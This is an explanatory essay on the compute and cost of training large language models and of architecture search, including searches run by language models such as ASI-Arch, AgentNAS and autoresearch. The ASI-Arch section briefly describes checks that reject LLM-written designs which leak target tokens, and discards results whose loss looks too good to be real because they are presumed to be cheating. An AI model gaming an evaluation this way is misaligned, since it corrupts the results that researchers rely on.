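Another popular claim is that OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 1,024 A100s in 34 days. The numbers come from Narayanan and colleagues, most of whom worked at NVIDIA. They measured how fast their own software ran a model of GPT-3's size on 1,024 A100s, then calculated how long it would take to train on 300 billion tokens:

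> time ≈ 8 × tokens × weights / (chips × speed of each)
>
> = 8 × 300 × 10⁹ × 175 × 10⁹ / (1,024 × 140 × 10¹²) = 2.9 million seconds, or 34 days

That is 95 GPU-years on A100s. The same paper projects training times of 84 days on 384 chips and 23 days on 1,536. OpenAI's paper states that all its models were trained on V100s.

The formula has an 8 where the usual shortcut has a 6 because the software does the forward calculation twice. To save memory, it throws away most of the intermediate results of each prediction and recalculates them for the backward pass, which adds 2 FLOP per weight for every token. The measured 140 teraFLOP/s includes this repeated work, so dividing GPT-3's 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP by that speed gives 25 days, which is too short.

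The same problem could affect the estimate of 405 GPU-years. Patterson and colleagues do not say whether OpenAI's figure of 24.6 teraFLOP/s included repeated work. If it did, and OpenAI repeated the whole forward calculation, training GPT-3 took about 540 GPU-years.

### What GPT-3 would cost to train now

On H100s running at 56% of peak, as in the *Deep Ignorance* runs, training GPT-3 would take 156,000 GPU-hours, or 18 GPU-years. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives mid-October rental prices of $2.74 an hour in an index of transactions and a median of $3.53 in advertisements from 34 providers. At those prices, renting the chips would cost between $430,000 and $550,000, about a tenth of the $5.3 million for V100s in 2020.

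A utilisation of 56% may be optimistic for a model this large, but it is plausible. *MegaScale* (2024), which describes a large-scale training system, reports 55.2% for a model with 175 billion weights on 12,288 GPUs. At that speed, training on 300 billion tokens takes 1.75 days, which is 59 GPU-years on what seem to be A100s. Narayanan and colleagues had projected 95 GPU-years three years earlier. If an H100 ran at only 40% of its peak, GPT-3 would take 25 GPU-years and cost about $600,000 at the lower price.

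A newer chip would finish sooner but cost more. In late November, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B300, essentially the GPU that Reflection used for Beam, at $10.85 an hour.

| Chip | Speed (teraFLOP/s) | Share of peak | GPU-years | Price per hour | Cost of GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100, 2020 | 24.6 | 20% | 405 | $1.50 | $5.3 million |
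| H100, 2026 | 558 | 56% | 18 | $2.74 | $0.43 million |
| H100, 2026 | 396 | 40% | 25 | $2.74 | $0.60 million |
| B300, 2026 | 1,260 | 56% | 8 | $10.85 | $0.75 million |
| B300, 2026 | 473 | 21% | 21 | $10.85 | $2.0 million |

The last row uses Beam's utilisation during steady running. The B300 costs four times as much per hour as the H100 but has only 2.3 times its 16-bit peak, so at equal utilisation the H100 is cheaper for this job. The B300's price also covers more memory and much faster arithmetic at precisions below 16 bits, but training GPT-3 in 16 bits would not use that faster arithmetic. The comparison between the chips is rough because the prices come from different months and different kinds of index.

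### The largest training runs in V100-years

Epoch AI's highest estimate for any model is now about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, according to Our World in Data. That is about 3,000 times as much as GPT-3. Before that, Epoch AI listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The V100-years below use the speed that OpenAI measured for GPT-3:

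| Model | FLOP | Multiple of GPT-3 | V100-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10²³ | 1 | 405 |
| Beam | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 11 | 4,300 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1,600 | 640,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 3,000 | 1.2 million |

At Li's 28 teraFLOP/s, training GPT-6 Astra would take about 1.1 million V100-years. This conversion treats all arithmetic as equal. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* notes that Epoch AI does not adjust its totals for number format, and newer models often train partly in 8-bit or shorter numbers. The estimates also include fine-tuning, the further training after a model has learned from its main collection of text, while the GPT-3 figure covers only the main run.

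These are the largest runs with a public estimate, and there may be larger ones. About half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading ones. Some leading models have used much less. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays a statement from Anthropic that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 130,000 V100-years. A reply points out that the largest Claude models may have used more.

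From GPT-3 to GPT-6 Astra, training compute grew about 3.5-fold a year. Epoch AI puts the trend for leading language models since 2020 at 5-fold a year, which would have produced a training run about eight times as large as GPT-6 Astra's. One reason for the difference is that GPT-3 was far ahead of other models when it appeared, with ten times as many weights as any earlier model that used all its weights for every token. Another reason may be that figures for recent models are missing.

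At the H100 speed and price used above, GPT-6 Astra's training would take 53,000 GPU-years and cost $1.3 billion to rent. Companies that train such models usually own their clusters or reserve them for years, so their costs may be lower. The 2025 version of Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* estimated that the most advanced models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, counting only the part of a cluster's cost that falls within the training period. It also found that this spending was growing 2.4-fold a year, about half as fast as training compute.

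The largest known AI data centre has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, by Epoch AI's estimate. Running at 56% of peak, it could do the arithmetic for training GPT-6 Astra in 13 days. GPT-3's would take about six minutes if it could be spread over all the chips, but that isn't possible in practice because GPT-3 processed only 1,536 passages of text at a time and had to update its weights before starting the next batch.

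## What would it cost to search designs for a large language model, and what is done instead?

Zoph and Le's search trained 12,800 networks separately. The same search with networks the size of GPT-3, at 355 GPU-years and $4.6 million each, would take:

> 12,800 × 355 GPU-years = 4.5 million GPU-years on V100s
>
> 12,800 × $4.6 million = $59 billion

At the chip speed OpenAI measured, the totals would be 5.2 million GPU-years and $68 billion.

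| | Networks trained | Total work | Chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved Transformer search | 15,000 | 3.7 TPU-years | TPU v2 |
| NASNet search | 20,000 | 5.5 GPU-years | P100 |
| AmoebaNet search | 20,000 | 8.6 GPU-years | K40 |
| Zoph and Le's search | 12,800 | 61 GPU-years | K40 |
| GPT-3 | 1 | 355 GPU-years | V100 |
| Search at GPT-3's scale | 12,800 | 4.5 million GPU-years | V100 |

The chips differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

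Newer chips make the search less impractical. On H100s running at 56% of peak, the 12,800 runs would take about 230,000 GPU-years, and renting the chips would cost $5.5 billion. The largest known AI data centre could finish the runs in eight weeks, but they would find a good design only for a model the size of GPT-3, which dates from 2020. Training 12,800 candidates on the scale of GPT-6 Astra would take the same data centre about 450 years.

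To use less compute, developers either test small versions of a design and extrapolate, or search for better parts to put in an already trained model.

### Testing small and extrapolating

Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, falls smoothly as training compute grows. A common form of this scaling law is:

> L(C) = E + a × C^(−k)

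C is the training compute. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The constants a and k depend on the design. On logarithmic axes, the excess loss, L − E, plotted against C is a straight line with slope −k, so a few small runs are enough to draw the line and extend it.

Suppose a developer trains two designs at three small scales. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies design A's excess loss by 0.85 and design B's by 0.80:

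| Training compute (FLOP) | Excess loss, A | Excess loss, B | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 2.00 | 2.40 | measured |
| 10¹⁸ | 1.70 | 1.92 | measured |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.45 | 1.54 | measured |
| 10²⁰ | 1.23 | 1.23 | predicted |
| 10²³ | 0.75 | 0.63 | predicted |

A does better in all three tests, so a developer who just ranks the results will choose A. But the fitted lines show that B catches up at 10²⁰ FLOP, and that at 10²³ FLOP A would need 13 times as much compute to match B. The six small runs together take about 1/4,500 of the compute of one run at 10²³ FLOP.

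The prediction is sensitive to noise, though. If noise had raised B's excess loss at 10¹⁹ FLOP by 5%, the fitted lines would cross at about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP instead of 10²⁰.

A real crossing can be hard to tell from noise. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models using published recipes from several years. The NeoX recipe scored higher than GPT-2's at budgets from 10¹⁷ to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, but lower at 10¹⁹. Patel and Han suspect that noise in the exam questions used for scoring caused the reversal, because NeoX still had the lower loss.

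Kaplan and colleagues extrapolated from small runs to work out how to divide a growing budget between more weights and more data, and they recommended too little data. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, cite later studies that trace the error partly to the small size of the models. The corrected rule, known as Chinchilla scaling, gives similar results to the original at the scales Kaplan and colleagues tested, but the two diverge at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that by 2023 the correction was equivalent to having 3.7 times as much compute.

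### Primer, a search on small language models

*Primer*, a 2021 paper by David So and colleagues at Google, describes a search that tested small language models and then checked the winner at larger sizes. Each candidate was a short program in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, made of basic operations such as adding, multiplying matrices or taking a maximum. A program could include attention only by building it from these operations.

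Random sampling works poorly in such an open space. Among random programs as long as the Transformer's, 78% became numerically unstable within five minutes of training. The search therefore evolved copies of the Transformer, as the Evolved Transformer search had.

The aim was to find the design with the lowest perplexity after 24 hours on one TPU v2. Because the limit was on time and not on training steps, a change that doubled the time per step could still win if the model learned three times as much from each step. Two shortcuts reduced the compute. The program stopped every candidate after 7 hours at most, and it dropped the worse half at each of several hurdles before that, which saved another factor of 6.25:

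> 7 hours ÷ 6.25 = 1.1 hours per candidate
>
> 25,000 candidates × 1.1 hours = 27,500 TPU-hours, or 1,146 TPU-days

The candidates had about 35 million weights, one five-thousandth of GPT-3's. So and colleagues took the winning program apart to see which of its changes mattered, and two helped reliably:

- **Squared activations.** The Transformer's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, set negative values to zero. Primer also squares the positive ones.
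- **Small convolutions in attention.** Before attention compares the tokens, Primer mixes each token's values with those of the two tokens before it.

Some of the other changes did nothing, such as multiplying values by −1.12, and one usually did harm. Another made the feed-forward layers much wider relative to the rest of the network. So and colleagues left it out because it helped a lot at 35 million weights but less in larger models. The search never tested a larger model, so it could not have revealed this.

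These are the savings in training compute for the same quality:

| Weights | Compared with | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 35 million | Original Transformer | at least 1.7× |
| 110 million | Original Transformer | at least 1.8× |
| 537 million | T5, a Google language model from 2019 | 4.2× |
| 537 million | T5 with three improvements already known | 2.0× |
| 1.9 billion | A Transformer like one of the smaller GPT-3 models | 3× |

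The 4.2× figure is high largely because the original T5 was a weak baseline. The improved T5 reached the original's quality with 3.4 times less compute, so Primer's advantage over the improved T5 was only 1.2× at that quality. The advantage grew to 2.0× at the higher quality the improved T5 reached after full training.

Primer's savings seem to grow with scale, partly because a model of fixed size improves very slowly late in a long run, so a slightly better design can match its final quality much earlier. When So and colleagues chose the best model size for each compute budget, between 23 and 385 million weights, Primer saved a roughly constant share of the Transformer's compute.

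The search still quickly saved more compute than it had used. In the largest comparison, Primer needed 24,000 TPU v4 hours to match what the Transformer did in 72,000. That saved 2,000 TPU-days, more than the whole search took, and on much faster chips than the search used. But even that model had only about 1% as many weights as GPT-3.

### Searching for parts to put in a trained model

NVIDIA's *Puzzle* (Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues, 2024) searches for a version of a trained model that runs faster on a particular chip, without pretraining any candidates. The researchers applied it to Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta with 80 layers. For each layer, they allowed 6 options for the attention part and 9 for the feed-forward part, including smaller versions of each part and leaving it out. That gives 54 choices per layer and 54⁸⁰, or about 10¹³⁸, possible models.

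The search has five steps:

1. Train each alternative part to reproduce the output of the part it would replace, given the same input. Attention and feed-forward parts train separately, so there are at most (6 + 9) × 80 = 1,200 parts to train, instead of 54 × 80 = 4,320 whole layers.
2. Measure how much time and memory each part needs on the target chip.
3. Put one alternative at a time into the original model and measure how much the model's predictions change.
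4. Choose one option for each layer so that the sum of these changes is as small as possible while the model meets the limits on speed and memory. A standard solver for such problems (mixed-integer programs) does this in seconds.
5. Train the assembled model to imitate the original.

Step 4 makes the enormous search space manageable by never running a complete candidate. It assumes that the damage from replacements adds up, so if one replacement changes the predictions by 0.01 and another by 0.02, both together change them by 0.03. The assumption fails when one part compensates for a weakness in another. Step 5 repairs some of the damage. It raised the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 78.4% to 80.2%. The original model scored 81.7%.

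The resulting model has 51 billion weights and fits on one H100. It keeps 98.4% of the original's accuracy across a set of benchmarks and generates 1.76 to 2.17 times as many tokens per second per GPU, depending on the workload. The whole process used less than 50 billion tokens, while Meta had trained the original on 15 trillion. By the usual approximation, the final training took about 2 × 10²² FLOP, including running the original alongside, or a little over one GPU-year on H100s.

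Bercovich, Ailon and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Puzzle for Mixture-of-Experts Reasoning Models with Application to GPT-OSS Acceleration*, used the method to shrink OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B to 88 billion weights. One option was to limit some attention layers to the latest 8,192 tokens. They scored this option with a test on long documents, because the usual score in step 3 is based on predicting the next token, which rarely depends on text far back.

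Their model generates tokens 1.22 to 1.63 times as fast as the original on a machine with eight H100s, and 2.82 times as fast on a single H100 with long texts. The speedup per answer is smaller, at most 1.29 times, because the number of tokens in an answer can also change.

Another NVIDIA method, PostNAS, changes only the attention. Full attention compares each token with all the earlier ones and has to keep data about each of them in memory. Linear attention keeps a summary of fixed size, which is much faster for long texts but worse at recalling details. Gu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Jet-Nemotron*, started from Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model with 28 layers, and froze its feed-forward weights. They then proceeded in four steps:

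1. They trained a supernet with both kinds of attention in every layer and searched it for the layers where full attention matters most. They kept it in two layers and gave two others attention over a limited window.
2. They compared existing types of linear attention for the remaining layers and chose the most accurate.
3. They designed an improved version of it by hand.
4. They tried nine combinations of sizes for its parts and kept one that was more accurate at the same speed.

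The resulting model, Jet-Nemotron-2B, scores 60.8% on MMLU, slightly higher than Qwen3-1.7B-Base at 60.3%. It generates text 47 times as fast as Qwen3 with 64,000 tokens of context, and 53.6 times as fast with 256,000. Qwen3 is an easy model to beat on speed, because it keeps four times as much data per token as Qwen2.5 does. Jet-Nemotron-2B is 12 times as fast as the Qwen2.5 model it started from at 64,000 tokens.

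*DASH* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the PostNAS search at 200 billion tokens, not counting 400 billion for training the final model. Training a model with 2 billion weights on 200 billion tokens takes about 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, close to the estimate for Zoph and Le's whole search.

DASH itself needs far less compute. Like DARTS, it learns a blend of the options in each layer, but it freezes all the weights and adjusts only each option's share of the blend. One search uses 12.3 million tokens and takes about 20 minutes on a single GPU. Preparing the linear-attention parts and training the final model take another 700 million tokens. With full attention in the equivalent of 9 of 36 layers, its design scored 87.6 on a test of finding information in long texts. The best earlier method for choosing the full-attention layers scored 86.3, and spacing those layers evenly scored 69.0.

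Similar searches have been used on other models. *JetViT* (2026) applies one to image models and finds that two layers with full attention are enough. In October 2026 NVIDIA released a model that it had compressed from 120 billion weights to 74 billion. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) describes how the search learned the architecture and retrained the weights at the same time.

All these methods make an existing model more efficient to run, which is a different task from finding the best design to pretrain. Gu and colleagues accept that their designs may not be the best to train from scratch. But they argue that a design that fails their test is unlikely to succeed in full pretraining, so the test can save developers from wasting large runs. That seems reasonable for small changes, but less convincing for a very different design, because the frozen weights were trained to work with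 the old one.

### Improvements that grow with scale

Primer's main changes saved roughly the same share of compute at every size, so a developer can find improvements like these with small tests. Gundlach and colleagues present evidence that the most important improvements in language models saved a share that varied with size.

By one estimate, better methods and data reduced the compute needed to reach the same language model performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. To find the source of the gain, researchers trained small models with and without well-known improvements. Together, the improvements reduced compute by only a factor of 7.9 compared with an LSTM, the recurrent network that language models used before the Transformer. Even with published estimates for changes the researchers had not tested, the total reduction was less than a factor of 100.

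Their explanation is that the gain depends on scale. They write it as a function f(C), defined so that the new method needs only C/f(C) of compute to match the old method at C. For the change from LSTMs to Transformers, the gain rose from 7.9 to 29 within the range of their experiments. Extending the lines gives about 77 at the compute levels of 2017. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the level they use for 2023, the total is:

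> 352 (LSTM to early Transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla scaling) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400

The first two factors make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The changes to the Transformer after 2017 hardly affected the slope of the line.

A developer who compared the two designs at the smallest scale would have correctly chosen the Transformer, but underestimated how much it would help. Small tests are more seriously misleading when a design starts out behind, like design B in the invented example.

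The estimate extrapolates very far from the scaling experiments, in which the largest Transformer had 29 million weights. In a newsletter about an earlier version of the paper, Epoch AI points out that the LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP while the conclusions reach 10²³. That version gave a total of 6,930, about twice the current one. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that better training settings might improve the LSTM's slope, since few people have studied how to scale LSTMs.

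Better data is a rival explanation. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that newer models do well largely because developers choose or generate training text that resembles what the benchmarks test. Gundlach and colleagues did not run experiments on data, but Patel and Han did. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, they found a gain of 12.0 from the data published between 2019 and 2025, compared with 3.7 from the model recipes.

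This result doesn't refute the claim about scale, because it also comes from small models. Patel and Han say that their runs were too small to show many of the gains from better recipes, and that careful filtering may matter less for large models. Epoch AI's newsletter concludes that data and scale both matter. It notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

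### How far cheap experiments can replace expensive ones

How much compute a search needs depends on how large a test must be before it ranks designs correctly. Suppose a developer tests each candidate with three runs, each ten times as large as the last. The table shows how many candidates the compute of one final training run would cover, and how long the largest test would take for a model on the scale of GPT-6 Astra:

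| Largest test, as a share of the final run | Candidates | Largest test on H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100,000 | 90,000 | 0.5 GPU-years |
| 1/1,000 | 900 | 53 GPU-years |
| 1/10 | 9 | 5,300 GPU-years |

Testing 12,800 candidates takes 14% of the compute of one final run if the smallest tests are good enough, but about 1,400 times the compute of a final run if candidates have to be tested at up to a tenth of full scale.

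One compromise is to test every design at a small scale and promote only the best to larger tests. This catches ideas that work only in small models, such as Primer's wider layers. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, is quoted in Epoch AI's newsletter saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." But this procedure would discard design B in the first round. Developers never see how designs like B would have performed in a large model, so nobody knows how common they are.

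AI companies have to decide how far to trust a small test. In Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* (2026), Ted Moskovitz, who leads Anthropic's Science of Scaling team, describes passing experimental results to the people who plan the big runs, to reduce uncertainty before they commit the compute. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), companies spend most of their compute on experiments partly because they need to test whether algorithms scale.

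Gundlach and colleagues infer that a limit on compute would slow both the discovery and the use of better methods. The inference is weaker for improvements in data. Patel and Han relay researcher Ryan Greenblatt's point that automated researchers could test many such improvements by training models on different data and comparing the results. No run in Patel and Han's experiments used more than 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about five hours on one H100. But if filtering does matter less in large models, developers would have to repeat the most promising tests at a larger scale.

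## Does it get cheaper when language models propose the designs?

Zoph and Le's controller could only pick from fixed lists of options. Primer's evolutionary search could build almost any program, but it changed its programs at random. A language model can write a candidate as ordinary code, so people no longer have to list every option in advance. It can also base each proposal on earlier results and on what it has learned from much of the published work on network design. But someone still has to train each candidate to find out how good it is.

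Yoshimura, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* that the fixed lists in hand-built search spaces ensure that every candidate will run. Primer's search space lacked that guarantee, and most random programs in it failed within minutes. Language models usually write code that works and can often repair it when it doesn't, which makes an open search space practical.

### One cycle of ASI-Arch

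ASI-Arch, which Liu, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, describe, looks for better kinds of linear attention. It starts from DeltaNet, a linear-attention network that people designed, and repeats four steps:

1. **Propose.** The program picks a parent at random from the ten best designs so far, and four others from the next forty as examples. A language model reads summaries of their results and explains what it wants to change in the parent and why.
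2. **Implement.** The same model writes the code. Another model compares the idea with the five most similar earlier ones and rejects repeats. Further checks catch code that would be too slow on long texts, or that would let the network see the words it is supposed to predict.
3. **Train.** The system trains the candidate, with about 20 million weights, on 1 billion tokens. If the run crashes, the model gets the error log and has to fix its code. The system stops runs that take two or three times as long as the others. It also discards any network whose loss is more than 10% below DeltaNet's, on the assumption that such a network is cheating.
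4. **Analyse.** A model compares the result with those of the parent and its other offspring, to work out which change made the difference. It then looks up relevant ideas in a collection drawn from nearly 100 papers. Later proposals can use all of this.

The score that decides which designs become parents has three equal parts:

> fitness = (loss score + benchmark score + judge's score) / 3

The judge is another language model, which rates the design's novelty, complexity and efficiency. Liu and colleagues added it because a search scored only on numbers may raise them without producing better designs. But the judge can also overrate a design that only looks clever, and its rating makes up a third of the score.

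### From 1,773 small models to five finalists

| Stage | Designs | Weights | Tokens | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 1,773 | 20 million | 1 billion | 10,000 |
| Second test | about 400 | 340 million | 1 billion | 10,000 |
| Final comparison | 5 | 340 million | 15 billion | not in the total |

In the first stage, 1,350 designs beat DeltaNet on both loss and benchmarks, so that test was easy to pass. ASI-Arch dropped the designs that were too large or complicated and trained about 400 of the rest at the bigger size. Liu and colleagues count 106 of these as state of the art.

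At the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per weight per token, one small candidate needs 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. It took 5.6 GPU-hours, or about 6 teraFLOP/s, which is 1% of the speed of the H100s in the *Deep Ignorance* runs. Such small models leave a modern chip mostly idle, and the GPU-hours probably include crashed runs and benchmark tests. The two stages together come to about 10²¹ FLOP, roughly 40% of the estimate for Zoph and Le's whole search.

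The five finalists averaged between 48.2% and 48.5% on eight accuracy measures. The best hand-designed network, Mamba2, scored 47.8%, while Gated DeltaNet scored 47.3% and DeltaNet 46.5%. The top design, PathGateFusionNet, sends its input down several paths, including a plain copy, short-range and long-range paths and DeltaNet's own rule, and learns how much of each to use. The other finalists are variations on this idea. The designs are new combinations of mostly known parts.

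### How much of the gain is real?

A lead of 0.7 percentage points over Mamba2 is small for experiments of this size. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu, a researcher at Meta, warns that noise often dominates comparisons between architectures even when the models have 1.3 billion weights and train on 100 billion tokens. The models in ASI-Arch's final runs had about a quarter as many weights and trained on 15% as many tokens.

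The lead over DeltaNet is larger, at 2.0 points, but more than half of it comes from BoolQ, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions. DeltaNet scored 52% on it, little better than a coin flip, while PathGateFusionNet scored 61%.

In the published results, the small tests also did little to identify the best designs. Liu and colleagues list 105 successful designs with their benchmark scores at both sizes. The ten that scored highest with 20 million weights averaged 43.45% with 340 million weights, the same as the average for all 105. The small tests used only 500 questions per benchmark. The list also leaves out the designs that failed, so the scores may have been better at weeding out bad designs. Training loss at the small size was a somewhat better predictor. The ten designs with the lowest loss at that size averaged 3.425 at the larger size, against 3.448 for the ten with the highest.

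The choice of baselines matters too. *Linear Attention Architectures* compares DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet with two other designs, Kimi Delta Attention and Gated DeltaNet-2, which ASI-Arch never compared with its finalists. ASI-Arch's final comparison also trained every network on the same number of tokens rather than for the same amount of time, so designs with extra paths were not penalized for the extra arithmetic. Primer's search avoided this by limiting training time.

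### Does discovery scale with compute?

Liu and colleagues' boldest claim is that they have found an "empirical scaling law for scientific discovery itself". They plot the number of state-of-the-art designs found against the GPU-hours used and get nearly a straight line.

We would expect a straight line from a search that never improves. If every trained candidate has the same chance of beating the baseline, twice as many candidates will produce twice as many winners, even if the candidates are random. The number of winners also doesn't measure how good the best one is.

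The best score is more informative, and it levels off. In a later version of their paper, Liu and colleagues ran shorter searches with a newer language model and tracked the best score, out of a possible 3, over the first 120 results. One search reached 2.35 within 20 results and stayed there through 100, then rose to 2.52. Another, which drew on papers selected by an AI, was also at 2.35 after 20 results, reached 2.55 by the 80th and then stopped improving. These are only a few short searches, and the score partly reflects the judge's opinion, but the results look more like diminishing returns than a law of steady discovery.

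### Letting the language model build the search space

Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, divide the work between a language model and a conventional search. Their system, AgentNAS, has three phases:

1. A language model examines the data and proposes up to eight networks at a time, along with training settings. Each trains for 30% of its planned epochs and at most an hour. This phase ends after 160 candidates at the latest, and the best network becomes the seed.
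2. The model cuts the seed into as many as 20 replaceable parts and writes up to eight alternatives for each. That gives at most 8²⁰, or about 10¹⁸, combinations, the same as the DARTS space.
3. The evolutionary method from AmoebaNet searches these combinations, training at most 160 more candidates.

AgentNAS beat the best published result on 11 of 17 tasks, which ranged from classifying satellite data to predicting the results of chess games. The seed alone did so on 10. AgentNAS trains at most 320 candidates per task, compared with 500 to 1,000 for the closest earlier method, which uses the *einspace* search space. Even so, the two methods' running times were in a similar range on the seven tasks where both are known.

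Weight sharing still needs far less compute than AgentNAS. On ten of the tasks, GAEA DARTS, a descendant of DARTS, took 317 GPU-hours in total on a V100. AgentNAS took about 3,400 on RTX 2080 Ti cards, though it found better networks on nine of the ten tasks.

The 17 searches together cost $988. The language model cost $220 and renting GPUs cost $768, even though the GPUs were old gaming cards at about 8 cents an hour each. Judging by the published running times, the eight GPUs were idle about two-thirds of the time in the first phase and a quarter of the time in the third. The language model plans each round using the results of the last one, so a slow candidate can delay the next round.

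AgentNAS also shows where the advantage of language models comes from. These are error rates on three of the tasks:

| Task | Random search in *einspace*, 1,000 candidates | Language model's seed | Random search around the seed, 160 more candidates | Evolution around the seed, 160 more candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 12.99% | 0.85% | 0.46% | 0.49% |
| CIFARTile | 69.10% | 11.20% | 11.28% | 8.48% |
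| Chesseract | 38.54% | 33.84% | 33.51% | 31.39% |

Random search does well in the space the language model built, just as it did in the spaces people built for DARTS. The model now does much of the design work that people used to put into the search space. The comparison with *einspace* isn't entirely fair, because the language model had already tested up to 160 networks and chosen its own training settings. But the settings explain only part of the gap. On CIFARTile, tuning the training settings of the model's first network lowered its error from 70% to 57%, while changing the design as well lowered it to 11%.

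### Why the language models level off

After a while, further proposals from the language model stop helping. Jeong and colleagues found that on several tasks, switching to evolution at that point worked better than spending more of the budget on proposals. They suggest that each proposal from a language model is almost a fresh sample, whereas evolution systematically recombines parts that have worked.

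The gain from switching to evolution is modest. When the whole process was repeated ten times on six tasks, evolution gave a statistically significant improvement on three. On Spherical, one of the three, the headline run cut the error from 45.1% to 38.7%, but the average over ten runs fell only from 47.4% to 45.2%. The second phase can also make results worse if the model is weak. With the small open model Qwen3.6, defective alternatives raised the error on the Language task from 2.4% to 52.9%.

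A related problem, according to Yoshimura and colleagues, is that a search run entirely by a language model inherits the model's biases about what a good network looks like. In their system, an algorithm that rewards diversity decides roughly what to change, and the language model fills in the details. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) combines the two in a similar way to tune training settings. A conventional algorithm runs most of the trials, and a language model that is given the algorithm's internal state overrides it on 30% of trials.

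### Five-minute experiments

The same loop can improve any part of a training program. AlphaEvolve, a 2025 system that the ASI-Arch paper cites as a forerunner, uses language models to modify programs repeatedly and keeps the better versions.

AI researcher Andrej Karpathy applied the idea to a small language model with a system called autoresearch. An AI agent changes the training code, trains the model for at most five minutes and keeps the change if the validation loss falls. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Together, these improvements cut the training time of a larger model by 11%.

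The newsletter writer adlrocha reports in *Auto-research* that the changes cut the time to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80 hours on eight H100s, which saves about 1.8 GPU-hours per training run. If each experiment used one GPU for the full five minutes, the search took 58 GPU-hours, and it would take 33 runs of the larger model to save that much compute. The gains carried over to the larger model, but it had only twice as many layers. Some gains from one session did not appear in the next, and Karpathy called such results "fragile". An agent that tests hundreds of changes on the same validation data will keep a few that improved the score only by chance.

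These agents may not be searching for architectures at all. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) points out that an agent that only adjusts settings, such as the learning rate, offers little beyond older tuning software. *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (Wijaya, 2026) used a version of autoresearch to separate architecture search from tuning. One agent could change anything in the training code, while another could change only the settings. Both worked on models with about 8.6 million weights, and each experiment took five minutes on one A10G GPU.

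On English text, the unrestricted agent lowered the loss from 1.153 to 1.123 bits per byte, and 81% of that gain came from changes to the architecture. On strings of letters that describe molecules, the agent that could change only the settings achieved about one and a half times the gain of the unrestricted agent, so experiments on the architecture were counterproductive there. Two of the most widely useful changes, a more efficient form of attention and gated layers, were already standard in language models and were presumably in the agent's training data.

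Wijaya also checked whether five minutes of training is long enough to compare designs. For 20 random architectures on the molecule data, the rankings after five minutes and after two hours had a rank correlation (ρ) of 0.54. That is enough to spot large improvements but not to choose between good designs. The study's 3,106 experiments took about 260 GPU-hours in total, and would have taken about 6,200 at two hours each.

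### Candidates per improvement

| Search | Candidates trained | Time for each |
|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le | 12,800 | 42 hours (K40) |
| AmoebaNet | 20,000 | 3.8 hours (K40) |
| Primer | 25,000 | 1.1 hours (TPU v2) |
| ASI-Arch, first stage | 1,773 | 5.6 GPU-hours |
| ASI-Arch, second stage | about 400 | 25 GPU-hours |
| AgentNAS, per task | about 265 | 1 hour (RTX 2080 Ti) |
| autoresearch | 700 | up to 5 minutes |

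The searches with language models trained between 7 and nearly 100 times fewer candidates than the early ones. The time for each candidate has not fallen consistently, because it depends on how large a test people think they need. Nor do the searches count the same things as improvements:

| Search | What counts as an improvement | Number | Candidates for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primer | A change that reliably helped | 2 | 12,500 |
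| AgentNAS | A task with a new best result | 11 | about 400 |
| autoresearch | A change worth keeping | 20 | 35 |
| ASI-Arch | A design that beat the baselines | 106 | 17 |

The numbers in the last column fall partly because the improvements get smaller. Primer's design cut training compute threefold in its largest test, while autoresearch's 20 changes together saved 11%. On a logarithmic scale, Primer's gain was nearly ten times as large but took 36 times as many candidates. By this rough measure, the language model needed about a quarter as many candidates for the same gain. This may understate its advantage, since Karpathy had already tuned his model carefully. On the other hand, Primer's gain held up in a model with 1.9 billion weights, far larger than the models used in its search.

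Better proposals therefore reduce the number of experiments needed, mainly by skipping the thousands of poor candidates that a search starting from scratch has to train. The reduction is greatest early in the search. Once the language model has used up the ideas it learned in training, further proposals mostly produce designs of about the same quality, as in ASI-Arch's list of 106 designs.

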